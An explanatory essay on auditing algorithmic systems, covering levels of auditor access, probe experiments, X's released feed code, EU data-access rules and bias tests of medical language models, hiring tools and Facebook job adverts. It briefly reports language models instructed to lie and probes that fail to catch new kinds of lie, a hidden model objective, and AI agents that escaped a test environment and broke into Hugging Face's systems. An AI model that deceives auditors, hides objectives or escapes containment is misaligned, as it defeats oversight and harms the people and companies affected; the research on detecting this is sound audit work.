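The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. Evidence of a harmful effect is enough to justify suspending a system, warning its users or demanding an explanation, and waiting for proof of the cause would leave people exposed. An overseer needs to know more before ordering a lasting repair or punishing someone. An effect also depends on the measure somebody chose. The hospital software treated Black and White patients about equally when judged by cost. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want every audit to record who set the objective, which alternatives they considered and why they thought the proxy represented the goal.

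Rules about group effects would also do little for the 100 patients who got drug A when the guideline supported drug B. They may have no ethnicity, age or sex in common, only a condition for which B was slightly better. If the system favoured A because of a sponsor's bonus, the legal case would depend on the payment, as it did for Practice Fusion's pain alert. If the system learned to favour A from the prescribing habits of doctors at clinics where A was heavily marketed, there may be nobody at the developer to prosecute, even though the 100 patients would still need different advice.

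## Deciding what the auditor gets to see

An auditor who suspects that the prescribing software favours drug A has to decide what to ask the developer for, such as outputs, scores or internals. Outputs are the system's recommendations for cases the auditor submits. Scores are the numbers those recommendations are based on, such as an estimated 71% chance that A is the better drug. Internals are the function's weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a particular case). The auditor can also ask for the code around the function, the training data, and process records, which are documents from the system's development such as objectives, test results, contracts and change logs.

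Outputs alone amount to black-box access. White-box access includes the internals, and people often call anything in between, such as scores, grey-box access.

| What the auditor sees | Question it can answer about drug A | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Does the software recommend A to more patients than the guideline supports? | Why it does so |
| Scores | For which patients is the choice a close call? | Whether the margin reflects medicine or money |
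| Internals | Does the function compute anything that tracks the sponsor's product, and do the outputs depend on it? | Whether anyone intended it |
| Code | Does anything change the scores after the model runs? | By how much, if the settings are stored elsewhere |
| Training data | Did the clinics that supplied the cases already favour A? | Which function the developer fitted to the data |
| Process records | What did the team set out to predict, and what did it reject? | Whether the finished system matches the documents |

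*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) discusses several kinds of access an auditor might have. Training data can reveal that a group is missing, but not how the model in use behaves, because different models can fit the same data equally well (model multiplicity). Details of the training procedure can expose a bad objective early. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed counted an emoji reaction as five likes. Facebook's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistle-blower in 2021. An auditor who had read the objective in 2017 could at least have asked the company to justify it.

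The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) recommends code audits to find out what a system's designers meant it to do and what it optimises. It also warns that a system's effects are hard to see in its code, and that individual engineers at large companies rarely understand how all the parts of their platform work. The Institute therefore wants regulators to have powers to read company policies, interview staff about their processes and measure outcomes, with technical tests as one part of the inspection.

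### How far outputs can take an auditor

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access. They point out that only the trained model gives direct evidence about the system people will use. Queries also let the auditor test cases that have not come up yet, including before release. The auditor can reuse the same test when the developer replaces the model, and black-box access reveals less of the company's technology than any other kind of access to the model. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to also inspecting every component after the crash test.

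New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, mainly by comparing how often it selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Cen and Alur think black-box access is probably enough for such an audit, provided the auditor knows the makeup of the applicant pool, because the law concerns outcomes and the auditor can estimate selection rates by sampling.

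They also treat an audit as a hypothesis test. Write *f* for the system and η for the largest gap in selection rates between two groups that the rules allow. Then let

$$g(f) = \left|\,P(\text{selected} \mid \text{group 1}) - P(\text{selected} \mid \text{group 2})\,\right| - \eta$$

The system complies if *g*(*f*) is zero or less. If it selects 30% of one group and 22% of the other, and η is 5 percentage points, then *g* is 0.03 and the system breaks the rule. In practice the auditor has only a sample, so somebody must decide whether to presume that the system complies. If the auditor presumes that it does, they have to collect enough evidence to overturn that presumption, and the employer does best by releasing as little data as it can. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't, the employer has to supply evidence that it does.

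Local Law 144 does not specify what the auditor should presume. Its rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant", but a significant result can only reject a presumption, not confirm it. If the auditor presumes compliance, an employer with a perfectly fair tool could therefore hand over data forever without producing a significant result. A well-chosen presumption may improve the auditor's access as much as a formal right to inspect the model, because it changes what the company wants to show.

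Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. According to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), they argue that auditors also need white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, for instance to code, documentation and deployment details. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions, show whether it followed good practice, or give an injured person the reasons a court may want. They also accept that access to internals may reveal more about how to fix a fault.

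The drug A example supports Casper and colleagues when an auditor wants to know why a skew exists, because no number of queries could distinguish the effect of the sponsor's bonus from that of the doctors' habits. Cen and Alur have the better case when the auditor only wants to know whether a skew exists, but they go too far when they write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the developer passes the auditor's queries to the real system and returns its real answers. Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation among the problems still to solve.

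### What queries, internals and computing power each buy

Cen has since worked with two colleagues to measure how much each kind of access helps an auditor. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), they simulated an auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out an audit from whatever the auditor could see. They varied how much access the probe had to the audited system's inner workings, how many queries it could use, and how many adjustable numbers it contained, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random draws.

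One task was to estimate a group gap, the difference between two groups in the share that receives a favourable prediction. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding the gap in some and penalising it in others so that its size varied widely. The probe was given between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group, and the classifier's responses. At the lowest level of access, each response was only yes or no. Higher levels added the raw score, then the intermediate values from three hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.

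Goyal and colleagues measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one. If a classifier approves 40% of one group and 25% of the other, the true gap is 0.15, and an estimate of 0.21 is off by 0.06. For probes with at least 10,000 adjustable numbers, going from few queries to many cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, but access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is roughly what one would expect, because a group gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs, so the auditor mostly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

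In a different task, the auditor had to catch a dishonest developer, who sometimes returned the system's response to a case other than the one the auditor asked about. A lender, for example, might answer a query about a rejected applicant with the response for a similar applicant whom the system accepts. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more small classifiers for this task. To make each substitute hard to spot, they chose a nearby case with the opposite prediction and a score about equally far from the cut-off.

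They used AUC to score how well the probe told substituted answers from honest ones, with 0.5 again meaning guessing and 1.0 meaning perfect. With predictions alone, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a bare yes looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. Averaged over all the other settings, seeing the score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and a bigger probe rarely helped.

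How much access the auditor needs here also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version, the team simply substituted the nearest case with the opposite prediction. Those substitutes tended to lie close to the cut-off and so had unusually weak scores, which allowed a probe with access to the score to catch nearly all of them.

The remaining task used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Each model was told either to be truthful or to deceive, then answered questions about whether simple statements were true, such as whether Bishkek is a city. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but never the instruction. The average AUC for the largest probe was as follows.

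| What the probe saw | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, word probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Text, word probabilities and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than a probe with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. Adding five more layers made little difference. The value of seeing internals also varied by model. With a smaller probe and 3,000 transcripts, full access raised the score by 0.21 for Mistral's model, which started at 0.78 from text alone, but by only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, which started at 0.91. An access level chosen by testing one model could therefore be wrong for another.

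The same probes did much worse on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that denied having information they had, picked a wrong answer because the user had announced a harmful purpose, or misdescribed their own character. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the wrong answers given to users with harmful purposes, the probes for Meta's Llama and for Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. With access to word probabilities but no hidden layers, they had scored slightly higher, at 0.57 and 0.56. On average, more training transcripts made probes that used hidden layers slightly worse at catching new kinds of lie.

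Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to spot traces of an instruction to lie. This should worry an auditor trying to catch a chatbot that quietly promotes a sponsor's loan or drug, because the auditor will probably have no labelled examples of that particular lie to train a probe on.

The results for group gaps and substituted answers come from tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and nobody knows whether they would hold for a hospital system with thousands of inputs. The researchers also trained the probes on more than a thousand classifiers whose true gaps or substitutions they knew, whereas a real auditor usually has one system and no known answers. The results are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, because a better method might get more out of the same access. The lie detection task used full-sized models, but with a benchmark rather than real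 conversations.

Still, the contrast between the tasks has a simple explanation in each case, which is a reason not to fix one level of access for every audit. Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. An auditor who wants to know how often the software recommends drug A should ask for more queries before asking for weights. An auditor who doubts that the answers are genuine needs to see more than the recommendations. Neither auditor would necessarily learn why the software favours drug A. In a separate experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team with only query access missed.

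### Reading the code of X's feed

Few auditors have worked from source code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one, a study of news apps, did so. They tried this approach on X, which released its recommendation code in 2023 and a large update in 2025. X's owner, Elon Musk, said in 2023 that outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

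The 2025 release contains about 615,000 lines of code spread over dozens of services, too much to read from beginning to end. Bekavac and Mayer used a method they call a backwards walk. They listed the components that X had publicly described as active or new, then started from the code that assembles the "For You" feed and followed its connections to each of those components. They set aside any code that the running feed never calls. For the rest, they traced every piece of information upstream until they found its origin in the release or reached something X had not published, which they recorded as a dead end. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace references between files and checked every claim about the code themselves.

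They then sorted the components into four classes of inspectability:

| Class | What the auditor can see | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | A rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but X sets the values elsewhere | A factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III, interface only | A call to a service or model outside the release | Labels such as "spam" from Grok, X's language model |
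| IV, opaque | A name | The list of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into the feed |

Suppose a paying user writes a reply, and X considers showing it to someone who does not follow that user. An unpublished model called Navi predicts the probability of each of 15 reactions, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The published code multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w*, adds up the results, and lowers the total once because the viewer does not follow the author and again because the post is a reply. With the default values in the code, the score is

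$$\text{score} = 0.75 \times 0.75 \times \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

The code names 30 ranking weights, all zero by default. With those defaults every post would score zero, so X must set other values in production, and the release does not include them. The missing values can reverse a ranking. Suppose post P has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post Q has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If a reply counts as much as a like, P wins by 0.11 to 0.07. If a reply counts 27 times as much, the ratio in documentation Twitter published in 2023, Q wins by 0.85 to 0.37.

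X's treatment of paid verification shows how a learned model can replace a rule that people could read. A blue checkmark on X comes with a Premium subscription. The code from March 2023 multiplied the scores of posts from authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not, so anyone who could read code could see the choice X had made. In the 2025 release the multipliers are gone, but verification status is one of the inputs to Navi. Nobody can tell from the release whether the model has learned to favour paying authors, penalise them or ignore them, or whether the effect differs from post to post.

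Bekavac and Mayer suggest finding out by obtaining scores for matched posts with the verification status switched on and off, which requires only black-box access to Navi. They learned what to test, and in which component, by reading the code, and a few thousand queries could provide the answer. In this case the argument over whether auditors need code or queries seems misplaced, since they wouldn't get far with only one.

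In total they found 13 dead ends. Besides Navi and the production weights, the missing pieces include the prompts and definitions behind Grok's labels, the process that selects evergreen posts, and the switches that decide which components run. Some code records how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts X serves to each viewer, if X turns that logging on. A comment in the code says the political label does not affect recommendations. Nothing in the release contradicts this, but services outside the release could read the label.

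The check for unused code also prevented false alarms. The 2025 release still contained parts of the 2023 feed that the new feed never calls, with 36 references to settings that no longer exist. One of those settings had let verified authors reach people who didn't follow them without the usual endorsement from someone in the viewer's network. An auditor who skipped the check could have reported it as a hidden privilege that X still grants.

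The study's main weakness is that the code X published may differ from the code it runs. Bekavac and Mayer could not observe which settings were active or what users saw. Their findings describe only the 2025 release, because they did not analyse the rewritten version X published in January 2026.

### What European law lets outsiders request

Bekavac and Mayer could do this work only because X chose to publish. Companies that negotiate access can keep it narrow. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions fixed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

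The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some rights that do not depend on a company's goodwill. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or children, and the Act lists the design of recommender systems as a factor in those risks. They must explain the main parameters of their recommendations in plain language and offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling. Regulators can require them to explain the design and logic of their recommender systems. Vetted researchers can obtain non-public data to study systemic risks and the measures against them.

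The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for researchers. They apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act, and must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and have disclosed their funding. They must also justify the data they want. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, requires the data to be limited in scope, necessary for the research and proportionate to it. If the application succeeds, the coordinator in the country where the company is established sends the company a formal request.

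The regulation lets researchers request much more than outputs. Its examples include the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations, records of what individuals saw and did, results of experiments on new features, and data on content moderation systems, including change logs. The company should also supply documentation that makes the data usable, such as codebooks and descriptions of the system's architecture. Each company must publish a catalogue of its data, but researchers may also request data the catalogue leaves out.

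It is unclear whether researchers can request source code. Bekavac and Mayer note that the Act's provision on researchers neither mentions nor excludes it. They present their 13 dead ends as a list of things to request. The larger gap is that an auditor of a hospital's prescribing software or a lender's credit score cannot use these rules, and even on a very large platform a researcher has to tie the request to a systemic risk. Separately, the Act requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits every year.

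### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies object that auditors could leak valuable technology or personal data. The concern is reasonable, and black-box access does not remove it. Goyal and colleagues point to research in which people used ordinary queries to work out features of a model's design, recover text from its training data or train a cheaper imitation. A company may therefore want to cap the number of queries, even though an auditor needs them more than anything else to measure a group gap.

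Laws differ on how far trade secrets and other commercial interests can limit access. California's privacy law, as quoted by Cen and Alur, does not require businesses to disclose trade secrets when they submit risk assessments. Under the European Commission's regulation, commercial interests can change how researchers get access, for example by adding security and confidentiality requirements, but are not automatically grounds for refusing it. The coordinator can require a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse the data on machines run by the company or a third party and cannot take the data away. To use personal data, researchers must also name a legal basis and show that they have assessed the risks to the people concerned.

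These arrangements answer much of the objection, because many reasons not to publish something don't apply to showing it to an auditor in confidence. If X published the exact thresholds of its spam filter, spammers would write posts that stay just below them. Showing the same thresholds to a vetted researcher in a locked-down environment would not help spammers. Bekavac and Mayer also propose disclosures that stop well short of handing over a model, such as the ranking weights used in production, the prompts behind Grok's labels with the measured accuracy of each label, and a list of the parts of the code in use.

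Some companies now give outside evaluators deep access by letting them work inside the firm, so nothing has to be sent out. Goyal and colleagues see a trade-off, since evaluators who work from outside have less access but more independence.

Requests can also be narrow. To learn whether X's feed favours paying authors, a researcher needs pairs of scores for the same posts with the verification status switched, and X could produce these without releasing Navi's weights or any user's name. But a company that computes the answers on its own machines could replace them with false ones, and Goyal and colleagues' experiment suggests that an auditor who sees only final answers could not notice. For a disputed system, it would be safer for a third party to run the environment and submit the queries.

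## Testing the advice from outside

Some researchers use the word "audit" only for tests that need only black-box access. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and co-author of the book *Auditing AI*, says audits work "without direct access to the internals of that system" (Scheffler, 2026, *Opening AI's black box*).

Suppose a pharmacist suspects that the prescribing software pushes drug A harder for patients with private insurance, because their insurers pay more for it. An auditor could test this in seven steps:

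1. State the skew in numbers. For example, "Version 4.2 recommends drug A to privately insured patients at least 5 percentage points more often than to publicly insured patients with the same condition."
2. Build the inputs, from real patient records where possible, and check that each contains everything the software normally receives.
3. Choose the comparison. It could be the same patient with different insurance, two groups of real patients, the guideline, or what later happened to the patients.
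4. Fix the number of cases and write down the analysis before seeing any output.
5. Run the queries in random order over a short period, and log the version, the time and the full answer. Submit some cases twice without changing anything, to learn how often the software disagrees with itself.
6. Analyse the results as planned. An auditor who tests twenty attributes at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the system has no skew, and should correct for this.
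7. Report the size of the gap, its margin of error, the queries that failed and the tests that found nothing.

The company should not learn the details of the test in advance. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* recommends this and advises auditors not to assume good faith. It describes an audit for HireVue, a seller of automated job assessments. The auditor read the documentation for one assessment and talked to staff and outside stakeholders, but ran no tests on the company's data or models. HireVue then misrepresented the result in a press release.

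### How many cases are enough

Suppose the software recommends drug A to 50% of privately insured patients and 45% of publicly insured ones. A small sample could easily miss the gap, or show one in the wrong direction. To decide how many cases to run, the auditor first chooses two error rates. With a significance level of 5% and 80% power, 5% of audits would report a gap when there is none, and 80% would detect a gap of the stated size.

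If the auditor compares two separate groups of patients, with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The values from the normal distribution are 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power. With rates of 50% and 45%, the formula gives about 1,560 patients per group, or 3,120 in all. The gap between the rates is squared in the denominator, so the number of patients needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. Detecting 50% against 48% takes about 9,800 patients per group.

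The auditor can save most of this work with paired queries. They submit each patient's record twice and change only the insurance field. Suppose the two answers differ in 9% of pairs. In 7% the software recommends A only to the privately insured version, and in 2% only to the publicly insured version, so the gap is again 5 points. If *D* is the share of pairs that disagree and *d* is the gap, the number of pairs needed is

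$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{D} + 0.84\sqrt{D - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

With *D* = 0.09 and *d* = 0.05, this comes to about 280 pairs, or 560 queries.

Pairing helps because patients differ in age, kidney function, other medicines and much else, and these differences usually affect the recommendation far more than insurance does. They add noise to a comparison of two separate groups, but cancel out within a pair because both versions of the record share them. The advantage shrinks as *D* rises. If half the pairs disagreed, about what one would expect from pairs of unrelated patients, the auditor would need about 1,570 pairs, and pairing would not reduce the number of records needed. Language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, which raises *D*. The auditor can use the unchanged duplicates in step 5 to measure how much of the disagreement is noise of this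 kind.

The auditor should report how many pairs disagree in each direction, as well as the gap. Suppose a system always gives the same answer to the same input, and it favours the privately insured version in 7% of pairs and the publicly insured version in another 7%. The gap is zero, but insurance status changes the advice for 14% of patients.

### Same symptoms, different patient

Mahmud Omar and colleagues used this design on a large scale in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2025). According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions varying the patient's background. TechTarget reports that half the cases were real and half synthetic. One version of each case was a control that gave no background, and the clinical facts were the same in all 32. The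 models produced more than 1.7 million outputs, or about six per model for each version of a case.

The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results. The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the record described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments at about six to seven times the comparison rate. They recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for patients with high incomes than for patients with low or middle incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, which held after correction for the number of tests.

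With 1.7 million outputs, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the sixfold ratio is more informative than any significance test. The design rules out the explanation that some groups were sicker, but a difference could still be medically justified, since a doctor might have good reason to treat a homeless patient differently. Judging that takes a clinical standard, and according to the review, neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences. An auditor looking only for denied care would have missed much of the skew, because several disadvantaged groups got more interventions, some of them invasive.

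The control version also does not show whether the software is worse than the staff it advises. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits, in which about a third of the most urgent cases received the wrong priority. Black men were 41% more likely than White women to get too low a priority. The models tilt the other way, towards urgent care for Black patients, so a hospital that adopted one might replace its existing skew with the opposite one.

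Results for one model may not apply to another. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that the biases varied with the model and the task. Qwen suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women as needing less pain medication. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined emergency triage for biases that appear only in particular combinations of sex and race. It also found that language models coped better than older machine-learning methods with missing data and unfamiliar patients, so a hospital could have good reasons to want a model despite its biases.

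*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 100 synthetic cases that varied the patient's background and the amount of clinical detail. An auditor can use this design to check whether a model relies more on a patient's background when it has fewer medical facts. Developers replace their models every few months, so a hospital should rerun such a test on the version it is about to install rather than rely on published results for an older one.

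### Accounts that imitate users

A social media feed depends on a user's viewing history, which a single query cannot reproduce. Auditors therefore set up test accounts, also called sock puppets, that behave like a particular kind of user, and record what the system recommends.

Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) used paired test accounts in *The DSA's Blind Spot*. The Digital Services Act forbids platforms from showing minors adverts based on profiling. The team created three pairs of TikTok accounts, each with one minor and one adult of the same interest, gender and location, and ran them over the same ten days. They collected 7,095 videos, and AI models that interpret images and text classified 1,346 of them as some form of advertising.

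As the law requires, the adverts that TikTok sells showed no sign of matching the minors' interests. Other commercial videos matched those interests closely, including videos in which a brand promoted its own products or paid someone else to do so, with or without a label. The match was five to eight times as strong as for the adverts TikTok sold and showed to adults. The Act defines adverts as only those promotions that the platform itself is paid for. If the team had tested only those, they would have found that TikTok complied, and they would have missed most of the targeting.

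The weak point is the number of accounts. Videos shown to one account resemble each other because the feed builds on what the account has already watched, so 7,095 videos contain less information than 7,095 independent observations. With *m* videos per account and a correlation of *ρ* between any two videos from the same account, a standard approximation is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

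The six accounts averaged about 1,180 videos each. If *ρ* were only 0.01, the combined sample would carry about as much information as 550 independent videos. The true value of *ρ* could be higher or lower, but an auditor with a fixed budget would generally learn more by adding accounts than by running the same six for longer.

### Impact ratios and New York's hiring law

Auditors of hiring software usually work with records of real applicants. They calculate the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer advances 40% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's rule of thumb.

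A low ratio can also be a fluke. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, follow the Commission's guidance and count a disparity as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. For selection rates *s*₁ (the higher) and *s*₂, groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ applicants, and an overall selection rate *p*, significance requires

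$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}} \geq 1.96$$

With 100 applicants in each group, rates of 40% and 30% give a *z* of 1.48, which is too low to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 300 in each group, the same rates give 2.57.

The yearly bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144 use impact ratios, but it is hard to find out how many employers comply. Employers have considerable discretion to decide whether their software falls under the law, so when a company publishes no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or has concluded that the law does not apply. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that calls this "null compliance" and treats it as a reason for the law's limited effect. Counting published audits would not give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers should have published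 one.

Another weakness of the law's guidance is that it lets a vendor give the auditor data from many employers, and its worked example appears to merge all the data before calculating the ratios. Suppose a warehouse and a bank use the same vendor, and each gets 100 applicants from group X and 100 from group Y.

| | X selected | Y selected | X's rate divided by Y's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 2.0 |
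| Bank | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

The warehouse selects X at twice the rate of Y and the bank does the opposite, so each has an impact ratio of 0.5 for the group it disfavours, but in the pooled data the two groups' selection rates are equal.

Pooling can also produce a false alarm. Suppose the warehouse selects 60% of applicants from each group and the bank selects 20% from each. If 20 people from X and 80 from Y apply to the warehouse, while 80 from X and 20 from Y apply to the bank, the pooled rates are 28% for X and 52% for Y. The ratio is 0.54, although neither employer treated the groups differently.

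### A hiring tool that passed

Bommasani and colleagues found the first of these problems in real data. The vendor pymetrics gave them records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant, and those below 0.5 get a "do not recommend". A recruiter is then unlikely to look at their application.

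Pymetrics had reason to think its models were fair. It tried to remove bias from each one, and its own researchers had published pooled results that raised no concern. Outside researchers it funded had examined seven models and confirmed that the training procedure constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Brookings considered this audit much more thorough than HireVue's but noted that the auditors published no bias figures for the finished models.

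When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, they also found nothing alarming. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest impact ratio was 0.90. The team then examined each position separately, following US guidelines. They left out positions where too few applicants had reported their race and corrected for the hundreds of tests involved.

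| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction | 136 of 772 | 75 of 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 82 of 772 | 47 of 883 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those 82 or 47 positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra applications recommended if the rates had been equal there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

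Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the research team, gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of their applications. The share of Black applicants who had applied to at least one of the affected positions was 30.7%.

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the result with an imaginary model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. She said this was "roughly the pattern we found", but the published figures suggest a less symmetrical one. Even before correction, only 17 of 877 positions showed adverse impact against White applicants. More likely, the many positions with small gaps diluted the ones with large gaps.

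The researchers do not yet know why the models are biased, according to Stanford University (2026). A model that treats groups equally in its training data may still treat them unequally among actual applicants, but nobody has shown that this happened here. The team had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted success at work. Under US law, adverse impact can justify an investigation without that evidence, but it does not prove that an employer acted illegally. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study, so the number of affected applications is probably higher. The data covers only one vendor, whose games may have little in common with software that reads CVs.

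The same records revealed a problem that no audit of a single employer could find. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got a "do not recommend" from all four, more than one would expect if the decisions were independent. To check whether these people had applied for unsuitable jobs, the team asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, including those for jobs they had never applied for. Each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so none of them was rejected for every job. But in a simulation where people applied more widely, though still to plausible jobs, they needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

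### Comparing advice with what happened next

An auditor can also compare recommendations with later outcomes, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they checked whether patients with the same score turned out to be equally sick. In lending, the obvious outcome is repayment. If borrowers from group Y default less often than borrowers from group X, the lender may be holding applicants from Y to a stricter standard.

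Averages can mislead here too, so an auditor testing whether a lender holds two groups to the same standard should compare borrowers who only just qualified. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%, whatever their group. Half its borrowers from X have a 9% risk and half a 3% risk, so 6% of them default. Half its borrowers from Y have a 3% risk and half a 1% risk, so 2% default. Both groups faced the same standard, even though the average default rates make it look as though Y faced a stricter one.

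A harder problem is that the lender never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Say it approves 300 of 1,000 applicants from Y, and 294 of them repay. Of the 700 it refused, 100 might have repaid, or 600, and the lender's records would look the same. The lender could learn more by approving a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off, at some cost, or by finding out how the people it refused handled loans from other lenders. Obermeyer and colleagues largely avoided this problem because the hospital had health data on patients whether or not they joined the programme.

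Advice can also change the outcome an auditor uses to check it. If the software flags a patient as likely to end up in hospital, and extra care prevents that, the correct warning looks like an error.

### Facebook's job adverts before two equality bodies

In 2025, two European equality bodies ruled against Meta, Facebook's owner, based largely on an outside test. The campaign group Global Witness had bought Facebook adverts for real vacancies in six countries. According to its report *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), the group's only targeting criteria were that viewers be adults who lived in the relevant country or had recently been there. It chose a campaign setting that shows adverts to the people most likely to click, and left the rest to Facebook. A lawyer for one of the complainants said in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da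 tescillendi* that the images and wording were gender-neutral.

Ekklesia reports that, across the six countries, men made up 90.9% of the people who saw an advert for a mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of those who saw one for a preschool teacher. In the Netherlands, 97% of the people who saw an advert for a receptionist were women. These figures are convincing because the adverts used the same settings. If men had used Facebook more during the test, all the adverts would have skewed towards men.

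Global Witness also placed the adverts itself, so it knew that the advertiser had not asked for them to be shown to men or women in particular. Meta's statement that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender therefore could not explain the result. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* describes an older experiment in which researchers lacked that knowledge. They used simulated male and female users to study adverts from Google, and the men more often saw adverts from a career coaching agency that promised large salaries. The researchers could not tell whether Google, the advertisers, the websites or other users had caused the difference.

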